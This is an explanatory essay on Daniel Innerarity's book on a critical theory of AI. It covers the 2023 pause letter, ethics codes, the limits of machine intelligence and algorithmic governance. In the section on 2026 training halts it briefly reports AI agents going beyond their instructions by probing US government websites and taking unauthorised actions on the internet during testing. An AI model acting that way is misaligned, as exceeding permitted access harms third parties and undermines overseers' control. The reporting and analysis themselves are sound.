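# Daniel Innerarity's "Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial" (2025): arguments and reception

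## The book and its case for a critical theory

In *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* ("A Critical Theory of Artificial Intelligence"), the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity asks what happens to democratic self-government when people hand their decisions to algorithms. Galaxia Gutenberg published the 552-page book in March 2025, a few months after it won the Eugenio Trías essay prize. Innerarity is a professor of political and social philosophy and holds the chair on artificial intelligence and democracy at the European University Institute in Florence, where he wrote most of the book. He finished it at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, and recalls wondering, in Theodor Adorno's former office, what critical theory Adorno would have written had he known today's AI.

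The institute was the home of the Frankfurt School, the twentieth-century thinkers who gave critical theory its name. They examined the social conditions and unquestioned assumptions behind existing arrangements to show that those arrangements could be different. Innerarity applies this method to what he calls algorithmic reason, a way of knowing and deciding by turning the world into data and calculating with it. The book's fourteen chapters fall into three parts. The part on theory covers machine intelligence, art, data and prediction. The part on practice covers digital infrastructure, automation, relations between humans and machines, and transparency. The last part, on political philosophy, has six chapters and covers control, governance, recommendation systems, justice, parliament and democracy.

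### Decisions that nobody seems to take

For Innerarity, the fundamental problem of AI is the growing transfer of human decisions to machines. Urteaga's (2026) review of the book, *Reseña de Innerarity*, lists examples from the chapter on automation, including automated markets, smart contracts, wealth advice and robotic surgery. In politics, the same transfer produces algorithmic governance, in which public decisions are made wholly or partly through automated data processing. Innerarity does not reject algorithmic governance wholesale. He grants that automation brings large gains in effectiveness, and even wonders whether not having to decide might sometimes be an advantage. But he is troubled by the question of who has authority when, apparently, nobody decides.

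Following the historian Jon Agar, Innerarity traces the roots of the computer to public administration, rather than treating machines as something that entered politics from outside. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes described the state as an automaton, an "artificial man", and also treated reasoning as a form of computation, which is why some call him the grandfather of artificial intelligence. Between 1820 and 1840 states began to count and classify so intensively that the philosopher Ian Hacking wrote of an avalanche of printed numbers. Max Weber and other sociologists later described bureaucracy as part of the same drive to rationalise that shaped industry. The first attempts to conceive of an automated government came from the new discipline of cybernetics in the 1940s.

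Large societies have always needed files, procedures and statistics to govern themselves. Officials valued these tools because they expected them to take whim and prejudice out of decisions, and people now value algorithms for much the same reason. A defender of politics therefore cannot simply side with human judgement against calculation.

Innerarity's reasons for going beyond Weber's theory are of unequal strength. One is that digital systems record data in binary form, so an administration can archive, link and recombine them at will. This is a real difference, though a sceptic could see it as only an improvement in record-keeping. The change in who acts is a stronger reason. Officials used statistical tables as instruments, whereas automation, Innerarity argues, follows to some extent a logic of replacement, in which machines decide by themselves in people's place. In systems that learn,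 the function that processes the data changes during training, so no official set the rule in advance, and tools invented to make the world calculable introduce a new kind of unpredictability. Representative democracy depends on a chain of responsibility that runs from each decision back to the people, and these systems make one link in that chain hard to find.

Innerarity sees three possible responses to this: stop the technology for a while, subject it to ethical codes, or examine it politically.

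### The case for a pause, and against it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* proposed the moratorium he has in mind, an agreed temporary halt to AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risk, published this open letter in March 2023. By early May, 27,565 people had signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

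The signatories argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether machines should be allowed to flood public debate with propaganda, take over even the fulfilling jobs, or perhaps one day outnumber and replace people. Such decisions, they wrote, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They called on all laboratories to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not act quickly. Meanwhile, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols and help policymakers set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and establish liability for harm.

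Innerarity thinks the reasons for the proposed six-month pause are good but the procedure is confused. He cannot imagine rival powers accepting a binding rule in the middle of a technological contest, and he sees no motive for dominant firms to accept a restriction that could lose them their position. His main objection is that a pause would worsen some risks while avoiding others. Training might continue in secret, making a largely open field opaque. Research that could save lives or energy would also stop, since basic research serves many fields. He also finds the proposal incoherent, and asks how six months could be enough to neutralise the threat if it is so grave.

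Some of this criticism misses what the signatories asked for. They wrote that they were not asking for a general pause in AI development. Nine days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers added that the pause would not affect AI research at large or products already on the market, and that a threshold of computing power could define which training runs it covered. A hospital's diagnostic software would hardly have come near such a threshold. The organisers also addressed the puzzle about the six months. They conceded that the work of governance would "undoubtedly take longer", but hoped that a pause would get competing firms to coordinate and would channel political will. Innerarity values such appeals for nearly the same reason, as rhetorical acts that draw attention to an urgent problem.

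The worry about secrecy is a better one, but its premise is shaky, because competition was already making the field more secretive without a moratorium. The week before the letter, OpenAI had released GPT-4 with a technical report that withheld the model's size, hardware and training data. The signatories proposed verification and the tracking of computing power, which was at least the right kind of answer, though the regulators needed to carry it out did not yet exist.

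The letter's complaint about unelected technology leaders deserved more of Innerarity's attention, because it is a claim about self-government, which is his own subject. He passes over it and treats the whole proposal as a misunderstanding of technology.

Innerarity contrasts what he calls political fiction with the European Union, which he thinks regulates AI faster and more effectively than anyone else. Even there, he writes, the AI Act, the Union's general law on the subject, took four years to pass and allowed two more for implementation. Four years is too high if one counts from the bill. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, Parliament and Council adopted it in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force that August, a little over three years after the proposal. The figure is right only if one counts from the Commission's white paper of February 2020. The slip doesn't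 weaken his point that a law involving so many parties cannot be hurried.

His praise of European speed looks less justified now. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of those duties had been due to apply in August 2026. The Union therefore paused part of the regulation while AI development continued, the reverse of what the letter's signatories wanted.

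Innerarity still prefers to regulate AI while it is developing. He borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship at sea because they cannot bring it into port. He also recalls Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, passed some twenty years before the motor car. It limited steam locomotives on roads to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, with a person walking ahead carrying a red flag. It turned out that people could control faster traffic, but this required better vehicles and better rules, which took time to develop.

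### What the halts of 2026 change

Events in 2026 contradicted the claim that leading firms have no motive to stop. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. In September it halted training again, hours after disclosing that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company said it would resume only once it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. In November, OpenAI's *Managing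 frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards, including sealed-off environments for models still under research and close monitoring of those in use inside the company.

Its rival Anthropic also slowed its training. The company suspended some reinforcement learning after agents in its testing environments took unauthorised action on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long initial phase of training, for the next model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American firms are rarely more than a few months apart.

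So leading AI firms do have reasons to slow down, including fear of what their own systems may do and pressure from lawmakers. But each company chose the timing and scope of its halt and the conditions for resuming, and neither could bind a competitor, so a halt by one firm was not a moratorium. After the August announcement, Axios observed in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking precautions but neither was stopping.

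People inside these firms describe the obstacle much as Innerarity does. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They argued that no single company or country could slow things down alone, but they did not ask for a pause, The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. The Future of Life Institute had offered the same diagnosis in 2023 and proposed a joint public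 commitment as the solution.

Innerarity and the advocates of a pause therefore see the same trap, but he doubts that anyone can get out of it. So far he has been right. In September President Donald Trump agreed with China's Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters, as Condon relates, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The same month White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers around the world still struggling to reach consensus. The organisers of the 2023 letter often cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, at which scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. This is a fair precedent for a research community stopping itself, but those scientists were not defending market positions against one another or working at the forefront of a contest between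 two great powers.

The remaining charge is that talk of a moratorium exaggerates what AI can do and distracts people from present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation. In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview for the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), Innerarity calls the wider mood "digital hysteria", a mix of wildly inflated hopes and disproportionate panic, and offers his book as a sedative. His calm rests on his view of what machine intelligence lacks. The advice to attend to present harms is sound, because a machine can treat people unfairly without being superhuman.

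It has dated as an estimate of danger. Innerarity finished the book in November 2024, when many people still considered AI agents escaping their developers' control hypothetical. By the summer of 2026, such cases were appearing in incident reports. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models, meaning that their behaviour departed from what their makers intended. In November, Altman and his colleagues argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

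Innerarity would probably distrust the witnesses. He remarks that success in building a technology doesn't make someone an authority on its future, and that extreme messages attract attention. His suspicion is reasonable when applied to a press release, but harder to sustain when a company gives up six weeks while competing closely with its rivals.

### What a code of ethics leaves out

Innerarity writes that if a moratorium restrains AI too much, ethics may restrain it too little. Institutions have issued more and more ethics codes for AI, and he finds that the codes offer less that is new as their number grows. He knows the usual complaints that firms use codes to head off regulation and that principles without accountability change nothing. His own objection is that codes urging people to use a technology well assume that its meaning depends on how it is used, and ignore how the technology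 itself shapes what a society can do with it. He argues that someone has to work out what widespread automation does to democracy before anyone can tell the owners of algorithms to respect democracy.

He illustrates this with a search engine. An ethical review would examine whether its searches are transparent and whether they discriminate. The engine would pass if its owner explained how it ranks pages and treated all users and sites alike, even if that one private company controlled much of the public's access to digital information. The review would not count this control as a fault, because nobody has behaved badly. For Innerarity, judging the company's position takes a political perspective. He argues that thinkers who treat politics as merely applied ethics lose that perspective, because not every question about a technology is about good and bad.

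Adela Cortina, emeritus professor of ethics and political philosophy at the University of Valencia, defends the recourse to ethics that Innerarity doubts. She also draws on the Frankfurt School, especially Jürgen Habermas, and on Habermas's ally Karl-Otto Apel. In *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?*, she does not discuss Innerarity, but she writes that recourse to ethics is a prime necessity for escaping ideology. Her applied ethics requires developers to do good, avoid harm, strengthen human autonomy, distribute benefits justly and protect nature. She asks whom any AI system benefits and whom it harms. She also holds that the people a technology affects should decide its direction, rather than a small group of powerful companies.

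The search engine no longer passes if it is judged by those questions. The example counts against a two-item checklist but not against Cortina's kind of ethics. Innerarity partly allows for this, since he directs his criticism at ethics "in the sense of codes of conduct".

Cortina and Innerarity still disagree, however. Cortina regards her principles as the established outline of a global ethics, which people now have to uphold against enormous economic and political interests. Innerarity thinks that automation unsettles the concepts in those principles. An instruction to strengthen autonomy, for example, gives little guidance until it is clear what counts as a free decision when a system has already sorted the options. Cortina's questions are enough for the search engine case, which needs no new theory. Innerarity's approach has to prove useful in harder cases, such as software that infers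 what citizens want from their digital traces, where everyone may appear to benefit and nobody seems to have imposed anything.

### Ideology without a conspiracy

For Innerarity, critique means going beyond appeals for responsible AI to examine the structural conditions that allow people to do the right thing or prevent them from doing it. He would ask what transparency means and what makes a regulation legitimate before asking how to secure the one or draft the other.

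Innerarity takes his motto from Max Horkheimer, who led the Frankfurt institute in its formative years and for whom critical theory declares that "it need not be so". Horkheimer and Adorno had described the Enlightenment as a programme to make the world calculable. Innerarity finds the same ambition among digital elites who treat every crisis as a technical problem with a mathematical solution. Applying the motto here means treating the present arrangement as one of several possibilities and looking for what hides the others.

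Critical theorists have called that obstacle ideology, often meaning something that somebody had an interest in hiding. Innerarity argues that the ideology of algorithmic reason is more a lack of reflection than deliberate concealment. People stop asking what kind of rationality they are dealing with and come to assume that there is no other. He finds this lack of reflection even in the habit of speaking about the "impact" of technology, as if it arrived from outside. He prefers to see digitalisation as mirroring changes in the structure of society.

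The redefinition explains how an arrangement can persist without conspirators. A welfare office that adopts a scoring system because it looks neutral is not hiding anything. But the new meaning also makes it harder to ask who gains when nobody is concealing anything. Cortina keeps closer to the older sense when she attributes ideology to those who promise a general AI without sufficient scientific basis and out of a desire for economic and political power. Both accounts can apply to the same purchase when the seller exaggerates what the system can do and the buyer does not question it.

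Innerarity also argues that critics who do not understand and respect the complexity of what they criticise produce only moralising exhortation. That complexity includes institutions and interests as well as code, so he rejects the "technological nationalism" that treats scholars from the humanities and social sciences as foreigners in the field. This is a good standard for critics, but his own treatment of the moratorium falls short of it. He asks what exactly the signatories would have stopped, although they had limited their request to the training of models beyond GPT-4.

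Marxist critics of AI start instead from capital. Ramírez Chaves (2026) reviews one of the main examples, *Inhuman Power* by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff. They argue that AI is essentially a product of capital and serves it by reducing the labour that production requires and increasing surplus value, the part of the workers' output that goes to the owners. Their remedy therefore concerns ownership of the means of production. Like Innerarity, they insist on technical knowledge, because they think effective criticism needs some familiarity with the science.

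The search engine illustrates the difference between a Marxist critique and Innerarity's, although Ramírez Chaves does not mention Innerarity and Innerarity does not draw the comparison in his introduction. A Marxist would ask who owns the search engine and how the pursuit of profit produced its monopoly. Innerarity asks what happens to self-government when the public depends on one search engine for so much of what it can know. Nationalising the search engine would settle the question of ownership, but the public would still depend on it. However, Innerarity observes that big data has accumulated commercial and economic power, but his introduction offers no theory of why, which a critic who wants to change structural conditions needs.

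Innerarity's own proposal is still general. When his interviewer at UOC asked what option remains if a moratorium is unrealistic and ethics is insufficient, he called for an AI whose entire life cycle would involve explicit, and even political, human intervention. His answer leaves open who would intervene, when, and with what power to overrule the machine.

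## What machine intelligence is and what it lacks

Innerarity's view of intelligence underlies both his confidence that people can keep a place in automated decisions and his charge that the moratorium letter exaggerates what AI can do. According to Urteaga, Innerarity grants in the book's first chapter that any device that takes over a human activity arouses fear, but he considers human and artificial intelligence more different and complementary than competitive.

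Innerarity told a Brazilian journal in *Nuevos desafíos en la era cibernética* (2024) that people who predict when machines will overtake us assume there is only one kind of intelligence, which humans and machines have in different amounts. He argues that human intelligence consists of understanding and reflection as well as calculation and speed, and that AI simulates only some of these aspects. Machines may therefore not be our rivals or threaten to replace us. This dispute is as old as the field. *La inteligencia de la inteligencia artificial* (2020), an article with the same title as the chapter, recalls that John McCarthy imagined machines that could replace human intelligence, while J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart wanted machines to augment it. Innerarity's view is closer to Licklider and Engelbart's.

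However, Innerarity moves too quickly from the difference between human and machine intelligence to harmony between them. Cars and horses move in different ways, but cars still replaced horses on the roads because travellers did not much care how they arrived. Human and machine intelligence likewise compete wherever an employer or a ministry wants only the output. Innerarity therefore has to show that some results are beyond what machines can deliver.

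### Seven marks of human knowledge

The chapter lists seven features of human knowledge, beginning with common sense, which Innerarity described to UOC as the fundamental difference. He means the ability to grasp the context of a situation and fill in gaps when information is incomplete. Machines lack it, he says, so "everything has to be spelled out for them". His example is a Dutch benefits system that treated a mistake by migrants with poor Dutch as fraud, where a human would have understood at once. If he means the childcare benefits scandal, as seems likely, the example only partly supports his point. A risk model picked out families for scrutiny, but officials handled the files and demanded full repayment over small errors, under rules that discouraged them from using common sense.

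This mark reflects a classic difficulty in AI, the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Innerarity invokes it in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023) and understands it as the problem of telling what is relevant in a situation. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who illustrated the problem with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its successor is built to work out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off just after it has deduced that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls.

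Reflexivity is the capacity to examine one's own thinking and ask whether a goal or a rule makes sense. Innerarity argues that algorithms cannot question whether something is valid. In *O sonho da maquina criativa* (2023), an essay on machine creativity, he uses art as an example. He says that people hardly know better than machines what art is, but they keep asking, while the question does not seem to concern machines.

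Implicit knowledge is what people know without being able to state it. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say which sign made her think so. Innerarity opens his 2020 article with Isaiah Berlin's description of judgement as the ability to integrate a mass of shifting, overlapping data that are too numerous and change too fast to be caught and labelled like butterflies.

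Innerarity devotes the most space, about ten pages, to inexactness, the ability to handle things without sharp boundaries. People can talk sensibly about poverty without agreeing on a threshold, whereas a benefits program needs a cutoff. In the 2023 article, he traces the difference to the zeros and ones of computing. He writes that even when algorithms work with probabilities, they end up giving binary answers.

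The marks of learning and economy both concern doing much with little. A child can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures, while a machine needs an enormous number. Economy means deciding well with little information, which Innerarity thinks people can do because they long had to survive without much of it. He adds that many human biases are shortcuts that can be useful. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives the example of a player who catches a high ball without calculating its path, by running so as to keep it at a constant angle of view.

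The last point concerns bodily intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, argued that skilled people cope with the world through their bodies, without consulting an inner description of it. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing the physics, and someone who had never ridden could not learn to balance from a manual.

Most of these marks are things people can do. Reflexivity and bodily intelligence also describe the kind of being that has them, which matters when machines start to do well on the others.

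### The late Beethoven and the average Rembrandt

The book's second chapter turns to art, and the 2023 essay sets out Innerarity's doubts about machine-made art. He argues that programs extract patterns from past works and recombine them, which produces more works but nothing properly different. He is not persuaded by listeners' failure to tell a machine's piece from a composer's, because resembling something well is not the same as being it. He adds that much of today's music follows a formula, so the confusion may show how simple our taste is.

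Innerarity argues that creativity in the strict sense means occasionally changing the rules, whereas machines learn to play within rules that somebody has already set. Researchers in Amsterdam trained an algorithm on Rembrandt's brushstrokes, and it produced a kind of average of his phases, which nobody could take for a prediction of what he would have painted next. Similarly, Innerarity argues, no program that knew how to compose like Beethoven could have written his late works, because they broke with everything he had done before.

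Innerarity concedes that people also follow rules most of the time, even when making art. He credits machines with a weak form of creativity and finds them useful because they spare musicians tedious transposition and let people without much talent paint or compose. They may even push artists towards work that no one can imitate, as photography pushed painters away from description and towards impressionism.

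The Beethoven argument does not separate machines from people. None of Beethoven's pupils could have produced the late quartets by mastering the earlier ones either, because nobody foresees a real break. Innerarity's other reason is that even a computer's apparently free associations are determined by algorithms. But human brains obey physical laws, and he does not take that to rule out human creativity.

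Mathematics is a harder test for Innerarity than painting, because taste does not decide whether a proof works. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and a computer checked every step of the proof. He found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

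Nobody had proved the hypothesis in more than 160 years, so Claude had no finished proof to copy. Either it did more than recombine old work, or recombination can achieve much more than Innerarity supposes. He could reply that the rules of logic were fixed in advance, that one person posed the question and that another steered the work. These points are true, but mathematicians have always worked on inherited questions under the same rules, often with a colleague's guidance, and nobody would call their proofs uncreative on those grounds.

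### Structured problems and wild ones

Innerarity's practical conclusion is that people and machines should handle different kinds of problems. In an interview with Silverio (2025) for the magazine Ethic, he says that machines make excellent decisions when a problem is well structured, with plenty of data, little ambiguity and a clear relation between inputs and correct outputs. People do better on "wild" problems, which have little data, a lot of uncertainty and several possible answers. For example, timetabling trains is a fairly well-structured problem, while deciding whether a shrinking town should keep its last school open is a wild one.

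The published interview credits the term to "Robertson". Innerarity almost certainly means Russ Roberts, the American economist who wrote *Wild Problems* (2022). Roberts writes mostly about private decisions, such as whether to marry or have children. These choices change the person who makes them, so earlier preferences are a poor guide. Innerarity applies the idea to public decisions.

The 2020 article reports a similar division, in which machines handle pattern-finding, statistics and routine cases, while people handle goals, value judgements and ambiguous information. Innerarity told Silverio that it makes more sense to speak of tasks than of jobs, since every job contains several tasks and machines will take over only some of them. If societies handle the change well, he expects less work, less drudgery and a fairer distribution of the work that remains.

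However, he contrasts routine, predictable tasks, at which machines excel, with creative ones, in which they help little, as if every well-structured problem were routine. The Riemann hypothesis had an exact test for a solution but no known way to reach one. Machines can now do far more than routine work where someone can check the answer. His claim that they help little with creative tasks is safer where people disagree about what would count as an answer, as they do about the school.

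### The case that training closes the gaps

A critic can say that the seven marks describe the machines of a particular period. In 1950 Alan Turing answered a similar list, which included the claims that a machine would never learn from experience or do something really new. He replied that people were generalising from the few machines they had seen. In his 2023 article, Innerarity portrays algorithms as "if… then" decision trees, which fits the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s much better than language models or the learning systems he describes in the book's introduction.

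The argument from zeros and ones is mistaken because binary hardware can represent things that are not binary. A network running on it can weigh thousands of possible next words by degrees of likelihood, just as neurons that either fire or stay silent can produce a vague thought. Implicit knowledge is a better example for the critic, since early programmers failed where people could not put their skills into words. Training overcame this obstacle, because a network can learn to recognise a face from examples without anyone stating what a face looks like.

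Innerarity has a better case on learning. Language models train on trillions of words, while a child learns to speak from some tens of millions. The child with the cat pictures has had years of practice at seeing, and a trained model can also pick up a new category from a few examples, but people still learn from far less data. This difference does not limit what a machine can do once it has been trained on enough data.

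Innerarity acknowledges the pattern behind the objection, citing "Tesler's theorem", which holds that people dismiss each new achievement of AI as mere calculation. Arithmetic was considered a leading sign of intelligence until calculators could do it. He welcomes this pattern as a reason for humans to redefine themselves, but a critic will see a list of missing abilities that changes whenever a machine acquires one.

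Innerarity's claim has become stronger over time. In the 2020 article he asked which properties of human intelligence AI had not yet imitated, and spoke of limits that "we are trying to overcome". By 2023 he attributed the limit, at least for political decisions, to the technology itself, "whatever its evolutionary state". This later claim covers every future machine, so examples of what existing machines do badly cannot establish it.

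### Does everything have to be spelled out?

SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, attempts to measure something close to what Innerarity calls common sense. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal traps. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Its makers used to say that this beat every model they had tested, including one that scored 81.9%, but they have since struck out that claim. The human sample was small, and the earlier gap was less than two percentage points.

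Google published a more thorough test in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five leading models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. They then grouped the questions into families of four close variants and put them to 18 models.

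The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%. Some of that drop is expected because a longer series of answers gives more chances for error. But a clerk who understood a question would rarely get a near copy of it wrong the next day, and an office that automates its decisions needs the same consistency.

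These results refute the claim that everything has to be spelled out for machines. The questions came without special instructions and were chosen because models had trouble with them. The results don't refute the weaker claim that machines infer what is left unsaid less reliably than their best performances suggest.

Unexpectedly, Kelly and colleagues also traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped far less than it did with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found a similar weakness. Accuracy was lowest in counting, at between 4.6% and 27.5%, and in an earlier round all eight models failed 61.8% of the counting items on every run. Innerarity puts common sense first in his list, but the clearest remaining weakness is in seeing, which is closer to bodily intelligence. This is only a hint in Dreyfus's favour, though, because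 counting mugs in a still photograph is very different from riding a bicycle.

### Judgement without a clear test

Open-ended judgement comes closer to what Innerarity reserves for people than answering everyday questions, which have right answers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one kind of open-ended judgement, the ability to choose informative experiments. They devised eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The person or model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard.

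Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The estimate is rough because it rests on only eight problems, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. Innerarity's mark of economy is deciding well with little, and here a machine got more out of each experiment than specialists did.

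The study also offers him some support. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so two somewhat older models had to work out what a good result would be. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, as one would expect if machines depend on well-structured problems. However, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never faced the hidden version, so their efficiency might have fallen just as far. The best experts were also better at doubting their own results. They first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas another Claude model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

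The study's AI-assisted review of 540 submissions by the models found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods, as Innerarity would predict, but the human experts did the same and invented nothing either. The study also leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving, because its authors chose the problems for both the models and the experts.

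### Doing a task and understanding it

If Innerarity means that machines cannot do what the seven marks describe, the evidence as of 2026 counts strongly against him on common sense and economy and weakens his case on creativity. He may also mean that machines do these things without understanding them or having any stake in the outcome. His references to understanding and reflection, and his remark that the nature of art does not bother machines, suggest that he believes this as well.

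Test scores cannot settle whether he is right about that. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. Searle concluded that giving correct answers does not amount to understanding. His critics replied that the man and his rulebook together might understand Chinese even if the man alone does not. Both sides expect the same answers from the room, so testing those answers cannot show which side is right.

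Having a stake is easier to define. A model that proposes a useless experiment loses nothing, as far as anyone can tell, while a councillor who votes to close a school may lose her seat and will go on meeting the parents in the street. Her stake does not make her decision wiser, and a stake can even distort judgement, but it means the parents have someone they can blame and remove. Accountability is therefore a reason to keep people in charge even of decisions that a machine would make better, whereas Innerarity's seven marks are mostly about competence.

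## Why automated decisions cannot replace democratic ones

The case for letting algorithms make public decisions starts from the failings of human officials, who tire, forget, act on prejudice and treat like cases differently. Innerarity (2023) concedes these failings in *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa*. He quotes the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, who argue that the real choice is between digital algorithms and human ones, each with its own faults, and he adds that a program's bias is sometimes easier to correct than a person's. Psychologists have also found that algorithmic methods predict what individuals will do better than human judgement does, according to *Predicting the Future* (Rona-Tas, 2020).

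Innerarity (2024) describes two attractions of algorithmic governance in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*. The first is the promise of objectivity, since a program applies the same criteria to everyone and can measure whether a policy worked. The second is the promise of closer attention to each citizen's wishes, since a government with enough data could fit health care, transport and energy supply to individual needs. He accepts that AI can help governments allocate resources, analyse large amounts of data, explore scenarios and handle repetitive procedures.

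César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist who studies economic development, went furthest with the idea of attending to each citizen. In a 2018 TED talk, he proposed an "augmented democracy" in which every citizen would have a software agent that learned from data they chose to share and voted on legislation for them. Citizens could pick the algorithm from an open market and decide how much to leave to it. Hidalgo argues that nobody has time to study hundreds of bills, so voters now leave them all to politicians who each represent many people, whereas an agent would represent only one.

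Innerarity names the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly as the defender of this view. O'Reilly wants the state to shrink to a neutral platform on which citizens set their own priorities. Hidalgo's proposal is harder to argue against, because his agents would still vote on laws and each voter could overrule her own agent.

### A transport plan from past journeys

Suppose a city bases its transport policy on phone locations and ticket records. The data show heavy car traffic between the suburbs and the centre at eight in the morning and almost empty buses at night. A system that projects these patterns forward will recommend a wider ring road and fewer night buses.

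In *Predicting the past*, Innerarity (2023) objects that automated decision systems learn only from what people have already done, and so give too little weight to intentions and changes of plan. For example, if a cleaner turned down a night shift because she had no way home, the data would not show that she wanted a bus. He quotes the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, who ridiculed forecasts in which the future is only more of the present: "more cars, wider highways, faster planes, bigger bombs".

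A forecast can also cause what it predicts. If the city widens the road, more people will drive, and the growth in traffic will seem to confirm the prediction. This is one reason Innerarity says that predictions are right too often. Their reputation is also better than their record, because successes attract money and publicity. He mentions the case in which internet searches supposedly revealed the 2009 swine flu before health authorities did. He could have questioned this example, since Google's flu tracker underestimated the first wave that spring and, in the winter of 2012–13, put flu-related visits to doctors at about twice the official figure.

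Relying on the past is not a defect specific to machines, since human planners have no data from the future either, and a good analyst can ask people about journeys they would like to make. The damage comes when a council treats the forecast as its policy. Innerarity fears that people increasingly ask how things will turn out and less often what future they want. Rona-Tas makes the related point that people predict the future in order to change it. For example, a council that expects traffic to grow by a fifth can build for that traffic or try to prevent it.

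The objection is stronger when a forecast concerns one person. Innerarity cites a US Federal Trade Commission report on a credit company that cut a customer's credit limit because other people who shopped at the same stores had poor repayment histories. He argues that in criminal justice, treating a statistical propensity as if it were an act threatens the presumption of innocence.

### Inferring wishes and forming them

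In what Innerarity calls the democracy of recommendations, officials would infer what people want from their digital traces instead of asking them, as Amazon does when it suggests purchases. Urteaga quotes the book's remark that recommendation systems seem to suit democracy because they suggest instead of imposing.

Innerarity distinguishes what people want from what they want to want, and he objects that algorithmic governance satisfies people's wishes but leaves less room for them to reflect on those wishes. In the imagined city, the algorithm counts a woman who drives to work every day as someone who wants roads. But she may dislike driving, and she may vote against widening the ring road after hearing from parents whose children's school is beside it.

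Innerarity's alternative is deliberative democracy, the view that collective decisions are legitimate when they come from public reasoning and not only from adding up preferences. Citizens who only supply data never have to consider whether their wishes are compatible with other people's, or what kind of society those wishes would produce. Innerarity uses Rousseau's terms to argue that automated aggregation is closer to the will of all, the sum of private wishes, than to the general will, which aims at the common good.

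Hidalgo could answer that an agent can present the parents' case to its owner and ask her again. Software can also help groups deliberate. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model that drafted statements of common ground for groups discussing divisive questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators more often than not.

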